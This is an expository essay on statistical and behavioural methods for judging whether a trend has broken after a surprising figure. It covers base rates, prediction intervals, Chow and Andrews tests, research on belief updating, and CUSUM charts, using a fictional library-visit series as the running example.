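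AI Impacts found at least one large, clear jump in 32% of the trends. A forum post, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of a different set of 50 technologies, or 24%. The post's guess is that a stricter review would confirm a third of those, which would lower the share to 8%. These are rates per trend, but judging whether a single data point marks a reversal requires a rate per observation. If a typical trend has 40 observations, 32% per trend comes to about 1% per observation. Even that is probably too high for an ordinary series, because AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* says the researchers mostly picked cases that looked likely to contain a jump.

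A short series may contain no breaks, but that doesn't make the base rate zero. The library's eight counts before the surprise showed no sign of a break, yet eight such years can't rule out a yearly rate of nearly one in three, just as the yield curve's eight correct signals couldn't. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary break and one imaginary ordinary observation to the record, which gives the library a rate of 10% a year. When comparable series exist, it is better to pool them with the library's. If other town libraries have had three breaks in 100 yearly counts, the combined record is three in 108, or 2.8%.

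A related rule uses only the age of the trend. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), a blog post about forecasts of AI progress, proposes it for trends that nobody understands well enough to model. If a trend has lasted t years, its chance of lasting at least s more is t/(t + s). A seven-year-old trend has a 22% chance of ending within two years and an even chance of lasting at least seven more. For the library, the chance of a break in year nine is 1/9, or 11%.

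The rule assumes that the observer first looks at the trend at a random time during its course. That assumption fails if a startling figure prompted the observer to look. In that case, the observer should use the base rate from the day before the figure appeared, to avoid counting the same surprise twice.

| Where the base rate comes from | Base rate | Chance of a break after an extreme figure |
|---|---|---|
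| Three technology records, full stops only | 1.1% a year | 12% |
| The same records, slowdowns included | 1.9% a year | 19% |
| Town libraries, pooled (invented) | 2.8% a year | 26% |
| Starts of American recessions | 3.6% a quarter | 31% |
| The same technology records, returns to growth included | 3.8% a year | 32% |
| British price index | 10% a month | 57% |
| Age of the library's trend | 11% a year | 60% |

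All the rows use the ratio of 12. For the library, the pooled record gives 26% and the age rule gives 60%, and both methods are defensible. An honest estimate would state that range and explain why one end is more believable. Here the pooled figure deserves more weight because it uses 108 observations, while the age rule uses one fact.

Forecasters often treat the certainty that a trend will eventually break as a high chance that it is breaking now. Astral Codex Ten gives two examples of forecasters who did this for years. UN projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates leveling off, and a series of solar power forecasts repeatedly showed growth flattening. Solar growth must slow eventually, but forecasters still needed to estimate the chance that it would slow in a given year.

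### Alarms that come from searching

If someone watches 20 unrelated series, none of which has turned, and tests each series' new figure at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Repeatedly testing one series has the same effect, with twelve monthly tests giving a 46% chance of a false alarm within the year.

Running 20 tests doesn't always make an alarm less reliable. If the 20 series measure different things and every alarm gets reported, about 27% of the alarms will still be real, because the calculation already allows for a 5% false alarm rate. Alarms become much less reliable when the 20 tests are different ways of looking at one series. An analyst might try several start dates, leave out an awkward year, switch to logarithms or compare against another baseline, and announce a break if any version shows one. If the versions were independent, a series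 with no break would produce an announcement 64% of the time, and a series with a break would nearly always produce one. An announcement would then be only 1.6 times as likely with a break as without one, down from 12 times for a single test, and would raise a base rate of 3% to only about 5%. Real analyses of the same data overlap, so the true ratio lies somewhere between 1.6 and 12, but a reader who sees only the chosen version can't tell where.

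The usual correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each uses a limit of 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm falls back to about 5%. But breaks of the size assumed above would then trigger an alarm at the first observation only 21% of the time, down from 60%. The remaining alarms are more likely to be real, with a 72% chance at a base rate of 3%.

The choice of start date can change the size of the excess. Fitting the trend to all eight years gives the library an excess of 4. Fitting it to only the last three, when the counts were 23, 25 and 25, gives a forecast of 26.3 for year nine and raises the excess to 5.7. Someone who says "compared with the recent trend" may have decided what counts as recent after seeing the result.

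The choice of measure can also affect whether a trend appears to have turned. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, compares four measures of capability with a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onward and finds strong evidence of a speed-up in three. Publishing all four is the right practice, because a writer who picked only one could have accurately reported either an acceleration or the lack of one, depending on the measure.

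Extreme figures also tend to be followed by less extreme ones, even when nobody does anything, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose that, across many libraries, the lasting part of a year's departure from the trend has a standard deviation of 1,000 visitors and the passing part 2,000. We should then expect only 1²/(1² + 2²), or a fifth, of any departure to last. A count 4,000 above the trend should on average be followed by one 800 above it. If the director meanwhile puts up a sign asking people to visit at quieter times, the sign will seem to have caused the drop, even if it had no effect.

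Announced shifts also tend to be exaggerated, because people announce the figures that cross a limit. If a real shift equals one standard deviation of the noise, a single measurement will cross the usual limit of 1.96 standard deviations about 17% of the time, and only when noise pushes in the same direction. The average announced shift is then about 2.5 standard deviations, two and a half times the true size. A real shift of 4 standard deviations crosses the limit nearly every time, and its average announced size is 4.05. Exaggeration is therefore worst for modest changes that barely reached significance, and claims of a trend reversal based on such changes most need a second measurement.

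### How people judge change without the arithmetic

Few people do these calculations before judging whether a trend has turned. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested people's intuition against a known right answer. A computer drew coloured balls from a "red" urn, which held mostly red balls. Before each draw, it might switch permanently to a "blue" urn with the proportions reversed. Participants knew the mix in each urn and the chance of a switch. After each ball, they stated the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned more for accurate answers.

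The mix was 60:40, 75:25 or 90:10, so the signal from the balls ranged from noisy to precise. The chance of a switch before each draw was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%, and the higher the chance, the less stable the setting. Forty students each judged 18 sequences of ten balls.

Two blue balls in a row show how much these conditions should matter. With 60:40 urns and a 5% chance of a switch, there are three possible histories:

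- The switch came before the first ball: 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0180
- It came between the balls: 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.0114
- It has not come: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.1444

The chance that a switch has happened is 0.0294 out of 0.1738, or 17%. With 90:10 urns and a 20% chance of a switch, the chance that one has happened after the same two balls is 96%. The example comes from *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025), which gives 92%, the value for a 10% chance of a switch. A person who answers 60% in both cases overreacts to the noisy urns and underreacts to the precise ones.

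Massey and Wu predicted this pattern and called it system neglect, meaning that people attend to the signal and give too little weight to the process that produces it. Their hypothesis concerns how reactions compare across conditions. In the judgment experiment, people underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions. In the condition with the most precise signals and most frequent switches, a blue ball should have raised the typical estimate by 23 percentage points but raised it by 12. In the noisiest and most stable condition, it should have added 6 points but added 2. The shortfall there was smaller in points, as predicted, but at least as large in proportion, so these raw figures are weak evidence of overreaction.

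The other two experiments provide stronger evidence. In one, with 32 students, Massey and Wu chose sequences for which the correct estimate was about the same in every condition. The students overestimated the chance of a switch in stable, noisy settings and underestimated it in unstable, precise ones. Of the 32, 29 mostly followed this pattern.

In the last experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They changed their predictions 16.1% of the time, while someone applying Bayes' rule would have done so 11.3% of the time. It makes sense to start predicting blue once a switch is more likely than not. In the noisiest, most stable setting, people started when the chance was 11% on average, and in the most precise, least stable setting they waited until it was 90%.

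People tend to conclude too soon that a trend has turned when the data are noisy and the trend seldom changes, as with many official statistics. They are more likely to recognize a turn too late in a fast-changing field with good measurements.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu (2026) repeated the task with 30 people in a brain scanner and estimated the chance of a switch implied by their answers. Participants treated a 1% chance as if it were 3.7% and a 10% chance as if it were 6.5%, so a tenfold difference shrank to less than twofold. Someone who made that error with the 1% base rate in the example above would put the chance of a break at 31% instead of 11%.

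Practice helps only a little. Li and colleagues gave each of 240 students 20 sequences from one pair of urns with a fixed chance of switching, and told them after each sequence when the switch had come. System neglect was slightly weaker by the end, and most of the learning took place with the 90:10 urns. Li and colleagues also calculated which fixed change in the estimate per blue ball comes closest to the correct answers. It is 5 percentage points in the noisiest, most stable setting and 58 points in the most precise, least stable one. No single step size suits both, and in noisy settings the feedback is too erratic for people to learn the right one.

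Coloured balls are very different from economic data, and real forecasters aren't shown the base rate. But Seifert, Ulu and Guha (2023) extended the research to pricing decisions, where Li and colleagues report a similar pattern. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) draws on evidence that includes 5 million bets on sports events and about twenty years of prices for options on American shares. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each piece of news gave traders little information, and too little near the end, when news was informative. In a card experiment with 500 people, participants treated very weak signals as twice as strong as they were. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people usually know whether news makes an outcome more or less likely but are unsure by how much, so they react moderately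 to everything.

Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people given the same information underreact when asked to infer the underlying state and overreact when asked to forecast the next outcome. Massey and Wu's results fit this, since their participants were mostly too slow when judging whether a switch had happened and too quick to change their predictions of the next ball. A commentator may therefore be cautious about saying a trend has turned and still publish a forecast that assumes it has.

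### Why one point should still move the estimate

People can easily misuse a low base rate as a reason to dismiss every surprise. Massey and Wu recall that the bicycle maker Schwinn took the mountain bike for a fad in the late 1970s. This mistake lost Schwinn its lead in the American market and contributed to its later bankruptcy. They also describe the opposite mistake by Xerox, which moved significant resources into X-ray chip manufacturing in the late 1980s because Japanese firms had done so, but the expected shift never came. They warn against reading much into such stories, because people select them for having ended badly.

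Suppose the base rate for a break is 3%, and the chance of an extreme figure is 60% if the trend has broken and 5% if it hasn't. One extreme figure then raises the chance of a break from 3% to 27%, so a forecaster who stays at 3% until certain is 24 percentage points too low. If the next figure is also extreme, the chance rises to 82%, but a forecaster who started again from 3% would reach only 27%. If the next figure is ordinary, the chance falls to 14%. The 82% would be too high if a temporary cause affected both releases, because the figures would no longer be separate pieces of evidence. A forecaster who revises after extreme figures but not after ordinary ones will drift towards believing in breaks.

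The best evidence on how skilled forecasters revise their estimates comes from a four-year tournament with almost 500 questions about world politics. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed 515 participants, who could change their probabilities whenever they liked. Those who made frequent, small changes had an average error score of 0.29, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). Those who made rare, large changes scored 0.43. The average revision was 20 percentage points, but it was 11 points among the "superforecasters", the top 2% of each season. Superforecasters also made about five forecasts per question, compared with two for other participants. People who often re-entered an unchanged forecast did slightly worse, after adjusting for how often and how far they revised.

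Small revisions were largely a sign of skill rather than its cause, because the people who made them had better forecasts to begin with and so had less to correct. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's scores with each revision shrunk by 30%, accuracy fell by up to 4%. Making revisions 20% to 30% larger improved accuracy by only 0.3%, but 65% of participants would have gained from larger revisions and 25% from smaller ones. On this test, people usually revised slightly too little. Another test in the same study found that forecasts fluctuated too much on average, except among people who made small revisions, so it is not settled whether people generally revise too little.

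A training experiment gives some evidence of cause. The organisers randomly assigned about half the participants to an hour of training, which included how to find comparable cases and calculate base rates. The training did not include advice to make small revisions, but the trained group's revisions were 12% smaller than the untrained group's, and their forecasts were more accurate. A forecaster who starts from a sound base rate has less need to make large revisions when news arrives.

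By these standards, the move from 3% to 27% is large, and the move from 3% to 9% for a figure just past the limit is well within the usual size of a superforecaster's revisions. But political questions mostly develop through frequent minor news, and Atanasov and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to fields such as drug trials, where data arrive rarely and each result is highly informative. An annual series with little noise is more like a drug trial, so a single release can justify a large revision.

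## Testing whether the latest point departs from the trend

The calculation that used Bayes' rule to turn a 3% base rate into a 27% chance of a break assumed that a series with an unchanged trend produces an extreme figure only 5% of the time. The actual rate depends on where the analyst sets the limit for an extreme figure. The usual rule of thumb, two standard deviations from the trend line, sets it too close. With eight past points, it gives a false alarm 17% of the time. Even if it caught every true break, an alarm would be only six times as likely with a break as without one, and would raise the chance of a break from 3% to 16% at most.

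### The prediction interval

For a straight line fitted by least squares to n points, Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* gives the interval for a new observation as

forecast ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here s is the residual standard deviation, which measures the typical vertical distance of the old points from the line. It is calculated by squaring those distances, adding them up, dividing by n − 2 and taking the square root. The divisor is n − 2 because the line's level and slope were both estimated from the same data. The date of the new point is x, the average date of the old points is x̄, and the sum runs over the old points. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. It is larger than the familiar 1.96 because s is estimated from a few points.

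The 1 under the square root represents the noise in the new observation. The 1/n term accounts for error in the line's level, and the last term accounts for error in its slope, which matters more the further the forecast is beyond the data.

The library's eight leftovers are all 1 thousand in size, so their squares add up to 8 and s = √(8/6) = 1.155. The years 1 to 8 average 4.5, and their squared distances from 4.5 add up to 42. For year nine the root is

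√(1 + 0.125 + 20.25/42) = √1.607 = 1.268

With six degrees of freedom, t is 2.447 for a 95% interval. The ninth count therefore has to miss the line by 2.447 × 1.268 = 3.10 residual standard deviations, or about 3,600 visitors, to be significant at the 5% level. The count of 32,000 misses by 4,000, or 3.5 residual standard deviations. If the old trend continues and the noise follows a normal distribution, the probability of a miss at least that large (the p-value) is 3.4%.

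With equally spaced points, the root for the next observation simplifies to √[(n + 1)(n + 2) / (n(n − 1))], so the limit depends only on the number of past points.

| Past points | Miss needed at the 5% level, in residual standard deviations | False alarms if the limit is two |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 | 26% |
| 8 | 3.1 | 17% |
| 12 | 2.6 | 12% |
| 20 | 2.3 | 9% |
| 80 | 2.0 | 5% |

The rule of two works for long series, which is probably why people trust it for short ones. Dividing by n instead of n − 2 when calculating s, as a spreadsheet's population standard deviation does, can make false alarms even more common in a short series. For the library, this gives s = 1, and a limit of two then produces false alarms 22% of the time.

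The other mistake hides real departures. If the analyst fits the line to all nine counts, the line tilts towards year nine's count of 32. The leftover for that year shrinks from 4 to 2.5 and s grows to 1.6, so the count seems to lie only 1.6 standard deviations from the trend. The analyst should therefore leave the suspicious point out of the fit, unless the test allows for it.

### Chow's test with one new observation

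In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow proposed a test of whether new observations fit a model estimated from old ones. As Dufour (1980), in *Dummy Variables and Predictive Tests for Structural Change*, writes it, the statistic is

F = [(SS_all − SS_old) / m] / [SS_old / (n − k)]

SS_old is the sum of squared residuals when the model is fitted to the n old points, and SS_all is the sum when it is fitted to those and the m new points. The model has k coefficients (k = 2 for a straight line). For the library, SS_old is 8 and SS_all is 17.96, so F = 9.96 / (8/6) = 7.47, which is above the 5% limit of 5.99.

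With a single new observation, Chow's test and the prediction interval are the same test. For the library, the square root of Chow's F statistic of 7.47 is 2.73, which is also the miss of 4 divided by its standard error of 1.46.

Dufour contributed an easy way to run the test. The analyst adds a variable to the regression that equals 1 for the new observation and 0 for all the others. Its coefficient is the forecast error, and any statistics program will print the standard error beside it. With several new observations, the analyst adds a separate variable for each to see which ones depart from the model.

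Dufour applied Chow's test and examined individual forecast errors for an equation linking growth in American output to growth in the money supply and in government spending. The equation was estimated on data from 1953–1969 and tested on the 28 quarters from 1970 to 1976. Chow's test rejected stability, but only two of the 28 quarters had clearly significant forecast errors, and without those two the test no longer rejected. The result is therefore much weaker evidence that the relationship changed around 1970 than seven years of drift would be.

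A rejection shows that the latest point departs from the trend, but it doesn't identify the kind of departure, and neither did the library's year-nine equation. Dufour notes that the test covers many more alternatives than a change in the model's coefficients.

A longer history doesn't fix this or guarantee detection. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* points out that tests for a break in the last few observations are not consistent, meaning that their chance of detecting a given break doesn't approach 100% as the series grows. Suppose the library had a thousand years of records and the level then rose by two standard deviations of the noise. Because the new count would still contain its own noise, the test would detect the rise only 52% of the time.

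### Ranking the new error among the old ones

The 3.4% for the library depends on normal noise, and eight leftovers are too few to check that. In 2003 the econometrician Donald Andrews published an end-of-sample test that avoids the assumption by comparing the newest error with the errors the same model made before. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, sets out the calculation, and Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, work through the case of one new observation. For the library it goes like this:

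1. Fit the line to all nine counts and square the leftover for year nine. This gives 2.49² = 6.2. (The new point belongs in the fit here, because Andrews's procedure allows for it.)
2. Leave out year one, fit the line to the other seven old counts, and square the error for year one. Do the same for each of the other old years. The eight results lie between 1.3 and 2.9.
3. The p-value is the share of old results that are at least as large as the new one.

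None of the eight past errors is as large as 6.2, so the formula gives a p-value of zero. But eight years is too short a record to rule out an error that large in an unchanged series. A better estimate includes the new error in the ranking. If nothing has changed, each of the nine errors is about equally likely to be the largest, so there is about a one in nine chance that it's the newest. The smallest p-value possible with eight past points is therefore 11%.

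Iacone and colleagues discuss a related rule that leads to the same limit. It raises an alarm when the largest error in a monitoring period exceeds every error in an earlier training period. Its false-alarm rate is the monitoring period's share of the combined length of the two periods. With one new observation, a 5% rate requires 19 past observations, and a 1% rate requires 99.

The count of 32 has a p-value of 3.4% by the prediction interval and 11% by the ranking. The ranking uses only the order of the errors. The prediction interval also uses the size of the gap between 32 and the rest, but calculating how rare such a gap is requires assuming that the errors are normally distributed. With eight points, I would report both p-values and call the evidence suggestive.

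When there are several new points, the test compares them as a block with earlier blocks of the same length. Hansen checked whether a forecasting model for American GDP had changed in its last three years, using eight forecast horizons and two versions of the test, which gave 16 p-values. One of them, 2%, was below 5%, but the other version gave 29% for the same horizon. If nothing had changed, 16 tests would produce an average of 0.8 p-values below 5%, and Hansen concluded there was no sign of instability.

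Tests designed for long-lasting changes can miss a large disturbance at the end of a series. Iacone and colleagues simulated two forecasters who were equally accurate for 79 periods, then gave one of them much noisier information in the 80th. When the variance of that forecaster's measurement error was eight times its usual level, Andrews's test detected the difference in 67% of simulations, while a standard comparison of average accuracy detected it in 3%, less than its nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The standard test divides the average difference in accuracy by an estimate of the noise, and a large final error raises both.

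Iacone and colleagues found the same effect in real data. From 2000 to 2019, professional forecasters' estimates of current American GDP were far more accurate than the naive assumption of no growth. The test statistic was −7.3, and values beyond about ±2 are significant. The forecasters also tracked the collapse and rebound over three quarters of 2020 well, so their lead over the naive method grew. Yet adding those quarters moved the statistic to −1.9, which is not significant. The researchers recommend evaluating such episodes separately.

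### When nobody fixed the date of the break in advance

So far the suspected date of the break has been known, because it is the date of the newest figure. But people often claim that a trend changed some time ago and that the newest figure makes the change clear. They pick the date by looking at the chart and finding a bend. An ordinary test at that date ignores all the other dates where they could have found one.

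In 1960 Richard Quandt suggested calculating the break statistic at every possible date and using the largest value. Nobody knew how large that value would be by chance until Andrews worked out its distribution in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (1993). The method became known as the Quandt-Andrews test.

A test for a break needs much higher limits when the analyst searches for the date than when the date is fixed in advance. For a change in one coefficient in a long series, the 1% limit is 6.63 if the date is fixed, but Hansen gives 12.16 if the analyst searches the middle 70% of the series. For seven coefficients, the limit rises from 18.48 to 26.72. An analyst who picks the date with the strongest apparent break and then applies the ordinary 5% limit of 3.84 will find a break in about 40% of long series that contain none.

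Those limits are valid only when the explanatory variables have no trend, so they don't apply to a line fitted against time. Analysts usually test growth rates instead, where a change in the trend's slope appears as a change in the average growth rate.

The search also leaves out the ends of the series, because a break near the end gives too few later observations to estimate the new coefficients, and the statistics become erratic. Hansen recommends excluding the first and last 15%. In a series of 40 observations, this excludes the last six, so the test cannot be used to check a claim about the newest one.

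Searching for a break closer to the ends of the data raises the false-alarm rate. In *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, van Norden (2010) simulated 652 months of American productivity data without a break. At a nominal 5% level, the test gave a false alarm 5.9% of the time when it skipped 15% of the data at each end and 8.6% of the time when it skipped only 5%. With 120 months of data, the rate was about 9% even when it skipped 20%. The false-alarm rate of Andrews's end-of-sample test instead rose with distance from the end, from 5.1% for a break two periods back to 9.0% for one 32 periods back.

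Even in the middle of a series, the published limits can be too low. Hansen tested American GDP growth from 1960 to 2011 with a seven-coefficient model and found a maximum of 27, just above the 1% limit, for a p-value of 0.8%. He then simulated many series with no break but with noise like that in the actual data, and recorded the maximum for each. The maximum was 27 or higher in 10.6% of them, so the correct p-value was 10.6%. This kind of simulation, called a bootstrap, takes seconds on a modern computer and is worth doing for any series of ordinary length.

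Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks. *Bootstrapping Structural Change Tests* (Boldea, Cornea-Madeira and Hall, 2018) describes two of the resulting tests. The first tests no breaks against a fixed number of breaks, and the second tests a given number against one more. Repeating the second test with one more break each time, until it no longer rejects the smaller number, gives an estimate of the number of breaks. Each extra break requires another search and therefore another set of higher critical values. It also divides the data into shorter segments, and the newest segment, on which the forecast depends, may contain only a handful of observations.

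Evidence that a trend broke doesn't establish when it broke. Hansen's best estimate for the date of the doubtful GDP break was the end of 1980. One standard method gave a 90% interval of three years around that date, while another gave an interval from 1981 to 2011, which excludes it. When two standard methods differ that much, the break is probably weak or absent.

### Six faults and what they cost

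The tests above mostly assume that one year's error is independent of the next year's. But the library may have two good years in a row because the same popular librarian is still there. With eight past points, the 95% prediction interval is about an eighth too narrow if the correlation between neighbouring errors is 0.5, and about a fifth too narrow if it is 0.8.

Correlation between successive points raises the false-alarm rate much more when a test compares averages over long stretches. If that correlation is r, the true variance of an average is then (1 + r)/(1 − r) times what the ordinary formula gives. With r = 0.5 the variance is three times as large, and a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 26% of the time. With r = 0.8 the rate is 51%.

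Correlation also makes a second observation weaker confirmation of a change. If r = 0.5 and nothing has changed, a count 4 thousand above the line is followed on average by one 2 thousand above it. *Tests for an end-of-sample bubble in financial time series* (Astill, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) deals with the problem by taking its limits from earlier stretches of the same series, as Andrews did. Those stretches contain the same correlation, so the limits account for it. The method needs a series long enough to provide these earlier stretches.

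Godfrey (2008), in *Testing for Heteroskedasticity and Predictive Failure in Linear Regression Models*, argues that Chow's test of forecast errors requires the noise to be equally variable throughout. If the noise's standard deviation doubles, a long series will cross the 5% limit 33% of the time even if its trend hasn't changed. If it halves, the test can miss real breaks. The standard deviation of Canadian productivity growth fell from 3.6% to 1.7% after the 1980s, so van Norden rescaled the data before testing.

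**Uneven spacing.** Suppose the library had skipped its count in year nine and the 32 came from year ten. Plotting it as the ninth count would put it 4 above the forecast, a significant departure, but at its correct date it is only 2 above because the line has reached 30. The interval is also wider, from 26.2 to 33.8, because the forecast reaches further beyond the data, so 32 now falls inside it. The formula handles gaps correctly, provided that x is the date and not the position in the sequence. This matters for anything that arrives irregularly, including AI models.

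Fitting a straight line to a curved trend can produce a false departure. For example, if a series starts at 100 and grows by exactly 10% a year, a straight line fitted to the first eight values forecasts 203.7 for the ninth, but the true value is 214.4. The miss is 3.15 residual standard deviations, just past the limit of 3.10, so it counts as a departure even though the growth rate never changed. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the values forecasts the ninth exactly.

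This fault shows in the residuals, which are positive at both ends and negative in the middle. Noise around the right curve has no such pattern. In a short, noisy series the pattern can be hard to see, so the analyst may have to try both scales and report whether the conclusion holds on both.

Measurement error has to be added separately when the newest figure is less accurate than the rest. If the library has always counted with the same accuracy, its counting errors are already part of the scatter around the line, and adding them would count them twice. But suppose the door counter was broken in year nine, and the staff estimated the total from a sample of days with a standard error of 1.5 thousand. The standard error of the forecast was 1.46 thousand, so the combined standard error is √(1.46² + 1.5²) = 2.10 thousand. The miss of 4 thousand is now 1.9 standard errors, short of the 2.45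 needed. Economic series often have this problem, because the latest figure is a first estimate and the earlier ones have already been revised.

Charts of progress often show only results that beat everything before them. If 20 results are drawn at random from the same distribution, the first ten contain 2.9 records on average (counting the first result) and the next ten contain 0.7. A chart of these records would show quick progress and then a stall, even though the distribution stayed the same.

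A record also depends on the number of attempts. With normal noise, the best of ten results is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred is 2.5 above. If the number of teams in a contest grows from ten to a hundred, the record should rise by about one standard deviation even if no team has improved. With a prediction interval fitted to records, that jump looks like a change in the trend. Avoiding this error requires collecting the results that set no record, or at least finding out how many there were.

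### Checking the method on past data

A p-value depends on assumptions that an analyst can't verify from a short series, but the analyst can test how the method would have performed on the same series in earlier years. In a walk-forward check, the analyst goes back to an early date, fits the trend to the data available then, forecasts the next observation and records the error, then moves forward one observation and repeats. For the library, a check that starts with four counts gives the following figures, in thousands.

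| Year | Forecast from earlier years | Actual | Miss | Miss needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0 | 19 | −1.0 | 9.6 |
| 6 | 21.2 | 23 | +1.8 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 24.2 | 25 | +0.8 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 26.7 | 25 | −1.7 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 28.0 | 32 | +4.0 | 3.6 |

The miss in year nine is more than twice as large as any before it. The method raised no false alarm in the four earlier years, but with so few years, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 53%. In year five, the limit was also so wide that almost no miss could have crossed it.

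The check is more informative for long series whose publishers kept the original figures. Van Norden applied Andrews's test to every quarterly edition of Canadian labour productivity data from 1990 to 2009. Significant results came mostly during recessions and tended to disappear abruptly as new data arrived. For example, the test gave strong evidence that the trend had changed in 1999, which persisted until a GDP revision in May 2002 removed it completely.

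To separate the effect of revisions from that of later observations, van Norden repeated the exercise with the final figures, using only those up to each date. The results were steadier but still changed as later observations were added. Revisions sometimes removed evidence of a change, but more often created it. An analyst in the 1990s could therefore have correctly reported no change in the data published at the time, even though the revised data show one.

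Many economically important changes are also small, which makes them harder to detect. In van Norden's simulations, the test needed about six quarters of data to have an even chance of detecting a doubling of productivity growth from 1.4% to 2.8% a year. It needed about five years to have the same chance of detecting a 50% increase.

Running a test at every date brings back the problem of searching. Nielsen and Whitby (2012), in *A Joint Chow Test for Structural Instability*, start from a test that is essentially a prediction interval recalculated at each date. They raise the limit so that the whole set gives a false alarm 5% of the time, which for 40 tests means about 3.2 standard deviations. (Methods for testing each new figure as it arrives face the same problem and spread the risk over time.)

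The false alarm rate for a limit that far out depends heavily on whether the noise is normal. In simulated series of 50 observations, Nielsen and Whitby's test gave false alarms 2.5% of the time with normal noise and 19.6% of the time with noise from a distribution that produces large values more often. Excluding series that failed a normality test lowered the second rate to 6.1%. The single-point test at the 5% level is less sensitive to the kind of noise, because both kinds cross a limit of two standard deviations about equally often and differ mainly further out.

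Each forecast in the table above uses all the earlier counts, which shows what an analyst would have concluded at the time. After a break, though, refitting starts to pull the line toward the new trend. Perron and Yamamoto (2018) recommend a fixed initial sample for detecting that a forecasting model has failed, because a growing sample takes in data from after the break. If the library's slope changed and year ten comes in at 38, that count is 5.1 standard errors above the line fitted to the first eight years, but only 3.1 above a line that includes year nine. A sensible compromise is to refit while building up the record of past misses, then stop refitting at the date of the suspected break.

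The same procedure can compare a straight line with a curve. A more flexible curve always fits the known data at least as well, so forecasts of points left out of the fit are a fairer test. At each step in the table, a parabola, which can bend upwards or downwards, fits the earlier counts at least as closely as the line does. For years five to eight, however, it misses the next count by an average of 2.9 thousand, compared with 1.3 thousand for the line. These larger errors are evidence against the claim that library visits were already curving upwards before year nine.

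Four forecasts are a small sample, and most of the parabola's disadvantage comes from two of them. The comparison also loses its value if the analyst tries ten curves on the same four years and keeps the best one, since that is another search for a good fit. It works best with two or three curves chosen beforehand for a reason, such as a straight line for growth by a steady amount and an exponential for growth by a steady percentage.

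## Deciding how long to wait and what to do meanwhile

An analyst who doubts a surprising figure can wait for the next one, but waiting delays the response to a real turn. With any detection rule, a stricter limit gives fewer false alarms but a longer detection delay, the time between a break and a justified call. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated data whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. The rule used there detects the rise 60 observations later. Halving the limit would have made detection much quicker but also caused a false alarm at observation 112.

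### Adding up small surprises

The oldest rule, which Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s and 1930s, raises an alarm when a single figure falls too far from its expected value, usually three standard deviations. It ignores every earlier figure, so a long run of moderately high ones never triggers it. In the 1950s E. S. Page proposed adding the surprises up instead. The method is called CUSUM, for cumulative sum:

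C = max(0, previous C + y − k)

Here y is the new figure's distance from its expected value, in standard deviations of the noise. Subtracting the allowance k each time keeps ordinary noise from accumulating, and the sum never goes below zero. The method raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. A second sum, with the sign of y reversed, detects falls. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best k is half the shift the analyst wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

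The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through a computer-generated series with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. From observation 8 onward, the mean is about 56.5. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the upper sum develops like this:

| Observation | Value | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | −1.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
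| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

At observation 8, for example, the sum is 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.59. The sum passes 5 at observation 12, the fifth after the change. No value comes near the three-standard-deviation limit of 65, and the highest, at observation 4, came before the change.

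The sum is less good at dating the change. It was last zero at observation 1, which suggests that the rise began at observation 2, six observations too early. The chapter's formula for the new mean averages from observation 2 onward and gives 55.2, which is too low.

### How long each rule takes

Statisticians compare such rules by their average run length, the average number of observations until an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. The chapter gives these values, assuming that the noise is normal and independent and that the old mean and standard deviation are known:

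| Shift, in standard deviations | Single-point rule, limit of 3 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

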